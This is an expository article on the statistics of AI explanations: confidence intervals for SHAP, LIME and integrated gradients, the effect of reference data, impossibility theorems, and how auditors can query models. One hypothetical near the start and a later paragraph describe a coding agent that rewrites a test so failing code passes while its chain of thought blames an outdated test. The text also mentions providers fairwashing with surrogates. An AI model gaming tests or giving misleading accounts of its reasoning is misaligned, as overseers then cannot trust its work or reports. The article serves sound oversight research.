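# Confidence intervals and manipulability for explanations used in AI oversight

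## What explanations are and how overseers use them

In AI oversight, an explanation is any output offered as an account of why an AI system behaved as it did. It can be a list of scores for the facts in a loan application, a diagram of a network's internal parts, or the reasoning that a language model wrote out before its answer. Overseers ask for explanations because they cannot read the systems themselves. A large neural network turns input into output through millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can find the reason for an output by following the arithmetic. AI is already common in regulated business. In the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of responding firms already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years.

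The provider is the company or person who supplies the system. The auditor is whoever examines it on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the public. The explainer is the method or software that produces an explanation. Often the provider chooses the explainer, sets its options and runs it. The auditor then receives a number or a picture and has to decide how far to rely on it.

### The kinds of explanation that reach an overseer

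An attribution assigns each input feature a numerical share of a model's output. A feature is one item of input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a document or a pixel in an image. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model on records from the online lender Lending Club to predict which borrowers would default, and examined one high-income applicant whom the model would have turned down. The applicant's risk score was 0.28, and the attribution assigned the largest share of it to the number of accounts the applicant had recently opened.

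Different people need different things from such a result. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial supervisors, separates explanations of a single decision, which matter most to the customer, from explanations of a model's general behaviour, which matter more to developers, regulators and validators (the staff who check a bank's model independently of its developers). The customer wants to know whether to contest a refusal or what to change before applying again. The validator must approve the model or send it back, and the supervisor must decide whether the bank may rely on it, sometimes under rules that require an explanation. Attributions can also reveal problems that outcomes don't show. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two applicants who differ only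 in a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them, which a comparison of approval rates would miss.

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates a complex one and that the overseer sees in its place. To build one, an analyst runs many inputs through the complex model, records the answers, and trains the simple model to reproduce them. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. At 95% fidelity, the surrogate gives a different answer from the complex model in one case in twenty. The overseer can't tell from that figure alone whether those cases are scattered or fall mostly on one group of loan applicants. Validators and auditors use surrogates when they have to judge a whole policy, for example whether a bank would be content to lend by the surrogate's rules. A provider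 can also choose a surrogate that makes an unfair model look fair, which is one form of fairwashing.

Both of those kinds of explanation deal only with a model's inputs and outputs. A circuit is a small part of the neural network inside the model that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They typically test the claim by switching the part off or altering it and checking whether the behaviour changes. Other ways of reading a network's internals include probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from the network's internal activity. Mainly developers' own safety teams, and the outside evaluators they give access to, use this work to decide whether a worrying behaviour has a mechanism they can monitor or remove.

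The last kind of explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. It appeals to overseers largely because they can read it without special tools. Safety reviewers use it to judge why a model took some action, and a monitoring program can scan it to decide whether to allow the next action.

Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to release a frontier model as a coding agent. In one trial, the agent is asked to repair a failing program and instead rewrites the test so that the program passes. In its chain of thought, the agent wrote that the test was out of date. The interpretability team attributes the rewrite to a circuit inside the model that becomes active whenever the agent takes this kind of shortcut. If the agent's own explanation is true, clearer instructions may be enough. But if the circuit is the better explanation, the agent games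 its tests and the release should probably wait. The reviewers' decision depends on which explanation they believe, and both look plausible.

### The Shapley value

SHAP is the most influential family of attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a 1953 method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In SHAP, the players are the input features and the proceeds are the model's score.

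Take a credit model with two features. With no feature known, the score is 10. With income alone it is 30, with debt alone 20, and with both 60. There are 50 points to divide, and the difficulty is that a feature's contribution depends on when it arrives. If income comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30 and earns 20, and debt then adds the remaining 30. If debt comes first, it earns 10, and income adds 40. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

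- income: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30
- debt: (30 + 10) / 2 = 20

The shares sum to 50, which is 60 minus 10. Income alone adds 20 points and debt alone adds 10, so the other 20 appear only when both features are present. The Shapley value splits those 20 points evenly between the two features. This is a sensible rule, but nothing in the model determines how many of those points are "really" due to each feature.

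For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *d* features, *S* is any group of features without feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are known. The bracketed term is how much feature *i* adds to the group's score. The fraction in front is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. The number of scores required doubles with each added feature, from four for two features to more than a million for twenty, so in practice explainers sample some of the groups or orders and estimate the rest.

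### Reference data

The formula takes *v*(*S*) as given, but most models need every field filled in and cannot produce a score "with income alone". An explainer therefore keeps the applicant's income, fills in the debt field with values from other cases, and averages the model's scores. Those other cases are called the reference data, baseline or background. In the example above, the numbers 10, 30 and 20 all depend on the reference data.

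How the explainer fills in a missing feature matters, as well as where the values come from. Merrick and Taly show this with a toy model that recommends applicants for a removals job based only on whether they are men. In their imaginary population, nine applicants in ten are men, and every good lifter is a man. A man who lifts well scores 1 against an average of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between the two features. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it fills in the missing feature only from people who match on the known one. Since every good lifter is a man, this method credits 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting. KernelSHAP, a widely used variant, fills in from the whole population whether or not people match, and credits the full 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. Both calculations are exact, so the difference is not due to sampling. An auditor checking for sex discrimination who saw only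 the first result would conclude that strength and sex counted equally, when the model did not use strength at all.

### LIME and integrated gradients

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's answers near one input. For a document, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted, runs each copy through the system, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a weighted sum that uses only a few words. The weights in that sum are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. They also thought LIME was fairly robust to the randomness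 of its sampling, but *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) shows that rerunning either LIME or SHAP can change which features rank highest.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suits neural networks, for which software can readily compute gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input alone is a poor guide, because a score that has climbed and levelled off has a gradient of zero even if the feature did all the work. So the method starts from a baseline *x′*, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*, and adds up the gradients on the way:

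$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions from integrated gradients sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only this method satisfies the properties they proposed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims have since appeared, and they give four other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

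Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even on simple models. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Changing the baseline can change the result just as much, without either result being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example in which the model multiplies two features and the input is (1, 1). Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives it all to the second feature if the baseline is (1, 0), because then only that feature changes.

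### Estimand, estimator, standard error, confidence interval

Suppose an auditor wants to know the average score a lender's model gives to the lender's 100,000 applicants. That average is the estimand, the exact quantity to be measured. Scoring everyone would take too long, so the auditor draws 400 applicants at random and averages their scores. This procedure is the estimator, and the number it produces, say 52, is the estimate.

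Another random draw might have given 51, or 53.5. The standard error is the typical size of this variation between draws. The auditor can estimate it from a single sample by dividing the standard deviation of the individual scores by the square root of the sample size. With a standard deviation of 20 and a sample of 400 applicants, the standard error is 20 divided by the square root of 400, which is 1. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from about 50 to about 54. The 95% means that if the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true average. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many applicants.

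An attribution also has an estimand, such as the Shapley value of income for this model, this applicant and this reference data, and an estimator, which samples reference cases or orders of arrival. The sampling error can be large. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of bicycle hire for a certain hour by comparing it with 100 other cases, and found an attribution of −10 for the hour of the day. The 95% interval ran from −36 to 15, so the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Many attributions are reported without an interval, and Covert and Lee (2021) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the original KernelSHAP provided neither uncertainty estimates nor guidance on how many samples to take.

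### Three questions to ask of any explanation

The auditor's interval of 50 to 54 is sound if the 400 files are a random sample of all applicants. If the complaint concerned the applicants the lender refused, the interval is precise but describes the wrong group. If the lender chose the 400 files, the formula returns an equally narrow interval, but the auditor learns about the lender's selection rather than about all applicants.

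Explanations raise the same three questions. Is the number precise? Does it measure what the claim is about? Could the provider have shaped it? A confidence interval speaks to precision and leaves the other two untouched, as the rejected Lending Club applicant shows. Merrick and Taly computed the attributions twice, once with all applicants as reference data and once with only the accepted ones:

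| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the reference group | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

No interval in either column was wider than ±0.0007. The two figures for the debt ratio differ by dozens of times that margin because they are good estimates of different quantities, and more sampling would only make each more precise. Only the right-hand column bears on the claim that debt played no part in setting this applicant apart from the people who got loans, and that claim is false. A provider could still file the left-hand column with a truthful interval, and a check of the arithmetic would find no errors.

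Even with the right reference group, an average attribution can mislead. In the bicycle example, the average attribution for the hour of the day was close to zero because positive and negative values cancelled, yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. A tight interval around that average would be correct but would still leave a reader thinking that the hour hardly mattered. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, so readers have no agreed standard for catching such mistakes.

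The coding agent's chain of thought raises the same questions. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same task can produce different reasoning on different runs. Reviewers could run the task a thousand times and estimate, with a narrow confidence interval, how often the reasoning mentions an outdated test. They still would not know whether the test's supposed age influenced the agent's decision to rewrite it. The developer asking for approval also trained the agent, and that training shaped how its reasoning reads.

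## Theorems on what an attribution can establish

An attribution can be precise, use suitable reference data and come from an honest provider, and still not answer the auditor's question. Auditors often want to know how a model would respond to a change, such as whether an applicant's risk score would fall if the applicant owed a little less, or whether a hospital's watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients may be no more help with such questions than guessing. They cite a study of cancer trials that used attributions this way, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

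### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions for an input *x* add up to the model's output for *x* minus its average output over the reference data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, it gives each feature the attribution that the feature's own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. The proof covers the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features from the whole population. Bilodeau and colleagues expect but have not proved a similar result for the version that fills them in only from matching people.

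The second term in the equation depends on the model's behavior on the reference data, which may be far from the applicant. This causes problems even though both properties sound desirable and developers often recommend methods because of them.

### A flat model and a steep one

In this example, a risk model has a single feature, debt in thousands. The applicant owes 10 and the reference point is 0. With one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is the output at 10 minus the output at 0. Here are three possible models, with straight lines joining the points shown.

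| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 8 | Output at 10 | Output at 12 | Attribution at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Steep near 10 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Constant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the flat model, debt gets an attribution of 50, even though paying off 2,000 would not lower the applicant's risk. Debt gets an attribution of zero in the steep model, where each extra 1,000 owed adds 5 points of risk. Both attributions correctly compare the applicant with somebody who owes nothing, but they don't measure the effect of a small change in debt.

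The general proof is similar. For any behaviour near 10 and any attribution, one can build a model that has both by setting the output at 0 to the output at 10 minus the attribution, then joining the two parts with a straight line. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since one can build such a function for each feature and add them up.

### The result as a hypothesis test

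Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model is flat near the applicant, and the alternative that it is steep. The auditor may use any rule, including a randomized one, to turn the attributions into a decision. Specificity is the probability that the rule passes a flat model, and sensitivity is the probability that it flags a steep one. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst, because the auditor doesn't know which model the provider has.

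A rule that ignores the attributions and flags 70% of models at random has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Whatever the percentage, the two add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can beat this:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The steep and constant models in the table have the same attribution, so any rule based on the attribution alone flags both with the same probability. If that probability is 0.7, the sensitivity is at most 0.7 and the specificity at most 0.3.

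The proof assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the range the question is about. If the question concerned debts from 8 to 12 and the reference debt were 9, the attribution would depend on the model's behaviour inside the range and would give the auditor some information about it. The feature must also vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so the proof does not cover a yes/no field such as home ownership. Finally, the proof assumes that the provider could have any of the models in the construction, which behave as chosen near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough to do this.

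The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete and uses no reference data. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient perfectly separates flat models from steep ones over a small enough range. Over a wider range it can fail too, since the slope at one point is weak evidence of how the model behaves further away.

### Tests on eight datasets

A theorem about the worst model a provider could have might not matter much for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone age) and three datasets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and drew 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the model's response. One task was to tell whether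 raising or lowering the feature would give the higher output, and the other was to tell whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On the images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. The image tests are probably weaker evidence, because each feature was a single pixel, which seldom matters much.

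The baseline for integrated gradients also mattered. Setting every feature to its minimum generally worked better than setting them all to zero, but a user could not have known this in advance. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. With it, an auditor could see which baseline the provider used, but not whether it was the right one.

### How far the result reaches

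The theorem describes the worst case over a very large class of models, and an auditor may do better on a typical one. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this possibility with a simple family of one-feature models, $ax^n - x$, where they draw *a* at random from a bell curve. Under their conditions on the reference data, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's slope more than a quarter of the time but less than half, so it is more reliable than a coin toss but still a poor basis for advising an applicant.

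An attribution can establish more when more is known about the model. If the lender can show that its risk score never falls as debt rises, then an attribution of zero in the one-feature example means that the output is constant from 0 to 10, which rules out the steep model in the table. A large attribution would still not show whether the score was changing near 10 or had levelled off long before.

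If the model is linear, a feature's attribution equals its slope multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so an auditor can recover the slope by dividing by the distance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) extends this result to smooth models that are nearly linear. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, give nothing to a feature the model ignores, and change little when the model changes little. For these methods, the paper bounds the difference between the attribution and slope times distance. The bound is proportional to the model's greatest curvature and also grows with the number of features, so it is most useful for models that have few features and curve gently.

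Even a linear model's attributions describe only the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients can all give importance to a variable with no statistical association with the outcome. A model may use such a variable to cancel noise in another. An auditor who read a lending model's attributions as a list of risk factors would then draw a false conclusion about borrowers, even though the attributions described the model correctly.

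Averaging over many cases can also support an inference that fails for a single case. The steep model has an attribution of zero at a debt of 10, but at 12 its attribution is 10, so a set of applicants with different debts would show that debt matters. This approach can fail when a model has several features. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found models that clearly depend on a feature although its SHAP value is zero for every realistic input. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel the feature's real effect.

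Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and *d* features, suppose the average size of a feature's SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε. Then the mean squared difference between the original model and some model that ignores the feature is less than *d*²ε. With ten features and an average of 0.0001, the mean squared difference is less than 0.01, so the typical difference is under 0.1. The guarantee covers only the average over shuffled cases, many of them unrealistic, so the difference could be larger for real applicants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an added term for sampling error.

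### Recourse and robustness

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to some popular methods, including LIME, because they are not complete. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method, complete or not, can both provide recourse and be robust. A method provides recourse if, whenever a change within a person's reach would get them a better decision, the explanation points towards such a change. It is robust if the explanation varies continuously, so that two nearly identical people never get very different advice.

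Their running example is a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. (One of the authors had struggled to get a photo accepted for a Dutch rail card.) Let *x* be how much brighter the background is than the person, and let the score be *x*². Suppose a user needs to raise the score by 1 and can change *x* by at most 2:

- If *x* is below −0.75, only a darker background works.
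- If *x* is above 0.75, only a lighter background works.
- In between, either will do.

The explanation must therefore be negative on the left and positive on the right. If it varies continuously, it passes through zero somewhere in the middle, and a user at that point gets no direction despite having two good options. Fokkema and colleagues tried LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on real photos. For one rejected photo, each method gave all the pixels the same value, so following the advice would not have changed the contrast.

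The theorem assumes only that the benefit to the user depends solely on the model's outputs before and after the change, that some users are dissatisfied but could become satisfied, and that there is enough room to move in at least one direction. When the aim is to reach a preferred class, the conflict does not arise for linear models or for models whose accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it. Listing every direction that works, instead of picking one, also avoids the conflict.

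An auditor therefore cannot treat a jump between the explanations given to two similar applicants as proof that the provider tampered with them. A rule requiring explanations to vary smoothly could do harm, because for some models a provider could comply only by giving some applicants useless advice. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* describes a separate conflict that arises when features are correlated. Circuits have a related weakness, because several different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

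### Asking the model directly

An auditor who can run the model does not have to infer its behaviour from an attribution. To find out whether a small change in debt matters, the auditor can change the debt, leave everything else alone and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many such queries are enough. Suppose that the output cannot change by more than *L* per unit of the feature, that the auditor searches a range of width δ, and that a change of at least ε is worth finding. Around the point where the output has changed most, there is an interval of width 2ε/*L* in which it differs visibly from its starting value. Each random query lands there with probability 2ε/(*L*δ), so after *n* queries

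$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The specificity is 1, because a flat model's output never changes. With *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The formula applies when the largest change lies well inside the range. If it lies at an end point, as when risk rises steadily with debt, the probability falls to 0.2, and the auditor needs twelve random queries to reach that sensitivity, or a single query at that end point.

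The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a sensitivity of about 90%. By the same formula, twenty features would take about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing queries does much better in the worst case, unless the auditor knows more about the model. The auditor also needs a trustworthy value of *L*, which a provider might understate.

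### Explanations that save queries

A good explanation can supply some of that missing knowledge. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) counts the queries an auditor needs to find out whether a classifier's decisions depend on a given feature. The provider answers each query with a decision and an explanation. In the paper's benchmark, the auditor uses no explanations and tries random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the decision changes in 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one where it changes.

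The most useful explanation in the study was the counterfactual, the closest input that would get a different decision. For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough to show whether the classifier uses a given feature. Suppose a lender's score is three times income minus four times debt, and age has no weight. The counterfactual changes income and debt in the proportion 3 to 4 and leaves age unchanged. If age had any weight, the counterfactual would change it too.

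Anchors did less well. An anchor is a range of input values within which the decision stays the same. A provider can truthfully give anchors that add no information beyond the decision itself, so in the worst case they save the auditor no queries. Typical anchors did help in experiments. On one set of income data, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries with anchors to estimate a linear classifier equally well. For decision trees, the explanation is the path of yes/no tests that led to the decision. Auditing a tree can take as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the average was far lower. On credit-default data, a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

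*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that counterfactuals are so useful because they answer the definite question of what would have to change to get another decision. Attributions are supposed to measure which features are "important", but different methods disagree so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

Yadav and colleagues assume that the provider tells the truth, that both sides have agreed on the explanation method, and that the auditor knows the model's type. If all the answers came from a model other than the one being audited, the auditor could not detect it, so Yadav and colleagues suggest handing the model to a trusted third party. If only the explanations might be false, the auditor can check them, but checking may take more work than it saves. Their formula requires about 18,000 samples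 to estimate an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Testing the 300 random pairs would take much less work and require no explanations.

An auditor who cannot choose the queries is in an even weaker position. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of customers, with only a random sample of cases and the provider's decisions and explanations for them. Each explanation is a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the case. To check the rule, the auditor needs other cases from that region, so the required sample size grows roughly in inverse proportion to the region's share of the population.

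That share can be tiny. In one of their examples, with *d* features, any linear explanation at certain points either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 features, that bound is less than one in a billion. SHAP attributions do not specify a region, so an auditor cannot apply this check to them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that without prior trust, someone outside the provider needs access to the model itself.

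## How confidence intervals for attributions are built and what they cover

An auditor with access to the model can compute attributions without relying on the provider's figures, but still has to know how far those attributions would move if another analyst repeated the work. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) lists several reasons why attributions vary. For SHAP, four matter most:

- The explainer tries only some of the possible groups or orders of features.
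- It compares the case with a sample of reference data, and another sample would give another answer.
- An average attribution for a whole model uses a finite set of cases.
- The model is the product of one training run on one dataset.

An interval covers a source of error only if its standard error includes the variation from that source. An interval can therefore be narrow because the analyst held most sources of variation fixed.

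### The explainer's random sampling

The simplest explainer, Shapley sampling, averages a feature's contribution over randomly drawn orders of arrival, so its standard error is that of any average.

KernelSHAP usually needs fewer model runs, because each group it tries gives information about every feature. It looks for one number per feature such that the numbers for a group's members add up as closely as possible to the group's score. With the right weight on each size of group, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values. Covert and Lee write the solution as

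$$\beta = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1} b - v(\text{all}) + v(\text{none})}{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

Here *v*(all) is the score with every feature known, *v*(none) is the score with no features known, and **1** is a column of ones. The matrix *A* records how often each pair of features appears in the same group, and *b* combines the scores of the groups that contain each feature. The fraction makes the shares add up to *v*(all) − *v*(none).

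The original KernelSHAP estimates both *A* and *b* from the sampled groups. The errors in the two interact when the explainer inverts *A*, which makes it hard to prove that the estimates are right on average. But *A* depends only on the number of features, so Covert and Lee calculate it exactly and estimate only *b*. Each attribution is then a weighted sum of averages over independent draws, and the central limit theorem applies: as the sample grows, the error of such an average approaches a bell curve. After *n* groups,

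$$\sqrt{n}\,(\bar\beta_n - \beta^*) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

where β* holds the true Shapley values and Σ does not depend on *n*. The variance of attribution *i* is therefore Σ*ᵢᵢ*/*n*, and its square root is the standard error for the interval.

This unbiased version needed more than 1,200 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy on German credit data, and 24 to 36 times as many on three other datasets. The original's bias was negligible in the same experiments, so Covert and Lee recommend using the original and estimating its variance from batches. An explainer that draws 10,000 groups can treat them as 20 batches of 500, compute the attributions separately for each batch, and divide the variance between batches by 20 to estimate the variance of the full run. This assumes that the original's variance also falls as 1/*n*, which Covert and Lee observed but did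 not prove.

The explainer can also sample groups of features in pairs. Whenever it evaluates a group, such as income and age, it also evaluates the complement, which contains all the other features. Every feature then appears exactly once in each pair, which removes some of the random variation from sampling. Pairing made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average across four datasets. Because the two scores in a pair are not independent, the standard error has to be calculated by counting each pair as a single draw.

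The 1/*n* rule also gives the explainer a way to decide when to stop. Covert and Lee stop when the largest standard error is below a fraction *t*, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If σ*ᵢ* is the square root of Σ*ᵢᵢ*, the number of samples required is roughly

$$\hat N = \frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i \hat\sigma_i}{\max_i \hat\beta_i - \min_i \hat\beta_i}\right)^2$$

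Suppose the attributions run from −0.20 to 0.30 and the largest standard error after 1,000 samples is 0.02. The target is 1% of the 0.50 range, or 0.005. The standard error has to fall by a factor of four, which takes 16 times as many samples, or 16,000 in total. In Covert and Lee's tests, such forecasts were somewhat too high early on and improved as samples accumulated. The rule suits a chart of all the attributions, but two features whose attributions differ by 0.01 could still be in the wrong order when sampling stops.

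These intervals are calculated as if each group's score were known, but the explainer computes that score from a fixed set of reference cases. The interval would be no wider if that set were small or unusual.

LIME has the same kind of sampling error, because each run uses a different set of altered copies of the input. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. These produce credible intervals, which are ranges that contain the quantity being estimated with a stated probability, given a statistical model and prior assumptions. In this model, the system's output for a copy is a weighted sum of the copy's features plus bell-curve noise, with less noise for copies closer to the original. If the closeness weights are the same, the interval is centred on the attribution that ordinary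 LIME or KernelSHAP would give.

In one example, LIME used altered copies of a record from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and ranked the features differently with 100 copies than with 2,000. The credible intervals overlapped with 100 copies, so no feature was clearly the most important, but with 2,000 the feature for being female clearly came first.

Slack and colleagues also estimate how many more copies the explainer needs:

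$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S$$

*S* is the number of copies so far, *s*² is the weighted average squared error of the linear fit, and π̄ is the average closeness weight. In the derivation, *W* is the distance from the estimate to either end of a 95% interval. If 200 copies give *s*² = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.5, an interval of ±0.02 requires about 1,340 more copies.

As the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the weights shrinks to zero, but the noise term settles at the error of the best linear approximation, because more copies do not make the system more linear. A very tight interval can therefore surround the weights of a poor approximation. Slack and colleagues report the noise term separately as a measure of fit, and an auditor should ask for both the interval and the noise term.

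### The choice of reference data

Merrick and Taly start from the fact that an attribution against a population of reference cases is the average of the attributions against each case in it. The explainer draws *N* reference cases, computes a full set of Shapley values against each one, and reports

$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where φ̄ is the average attribution for a feature and *s* is the standard deviation of the *N* attributions. The calculation takes no extra runs of the model, unlike methods that repeat the whole analysis on resampled data.

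In many cases, error from sampling the references matters more than error from the explainer's own sampling. The bicycle-hire model in Merrick and Taly's study has five features, so an explainer can try all 32 groups of features, and an interval for its sampling error alone would have zero width. But the interval over 100 references was too wide to show whether the attribution for the hour of the day was positive or negative. KernelSHAP's official software warned users who supplied more than 100 references, so many analysts probably worked with samples of about that size.

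When a model has too many features for exact calculation, the same formula can cover the error from sampling both reference cases and feature orders. For each reference case, the explainer draws a new random order of features and records one contribution, so the standard deviation of the *N* contributions reflects both kinds of variation. The draws must be independent. An explainer that used 10 references with 40 orders each would also have 400 contributions, but the formula would give too narrow an interval because contributions that share a reference tend to be alike.

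Neither version covers the choice of reference population. That choice changed some of the Lending Club attributions by far more than their margins of error. It can matter even more, as it did in another model Merrick and Taly examined, which predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person with no capital gains, the attribution for capital gains was −0.03 when the references were real people and −0.79 when they were drawn evenly from all possible values. Nearly all of the evenly drawn references had capital gains, while more than 90% of the real people in the data had none.

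Even when the references were real people, the average attribution hid differences between groups of them. Merrick and Taly grouped the references by the attributions they produced. Capital gains had an attribution of 0.00 against a group containing 55% of the references, but −0.70 against the 4% with a near-certain prediction of high income. Separate averages for each group, with their own intervals, are more informative here than a single average.

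The method does not work for the version of SHAP that fills in missing features only from matching people, because that version is not an average over single references. For this version, the explainer has to estimate how the features vary together. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes software with a range of methods for doing so. A poor estimate shifts the attribution but does not widen an interval that accounts only for error from sampling groups.

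### Tests for rankings

People often act on the order of the attributions more than on their size. A US lender that turns down an applicant has to give reasons, and according to *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023), lenders report the features that counted most against the applicant. If the order is wrong, the applicant may spend a year paying down debt when the number of open accounts mattered more.

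Suppose an explainer gives open accounts an attribution of 0.10 and debt 0.08. Each figure is the average of 400 independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.2, so each has a standard error of 0.2/√400 = 0.01. The standard error of the difference is √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.0141, and the difference is

$$z = \frac{0.10 - 0.08}{0.0141} = 1.41$$

standard errors from zero. At the 5% level it would have to be 1.96, so the order is not established.

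The threshold is 1.96 standard errors, rather than the 1.64 of an ordinary one-sided test at 5%, because the analyst chose the leading feature after seeing the results. If the two features mattered equally, one would still come out ahead, and its lead would exceed 1.64 standard errors 10% of the time.

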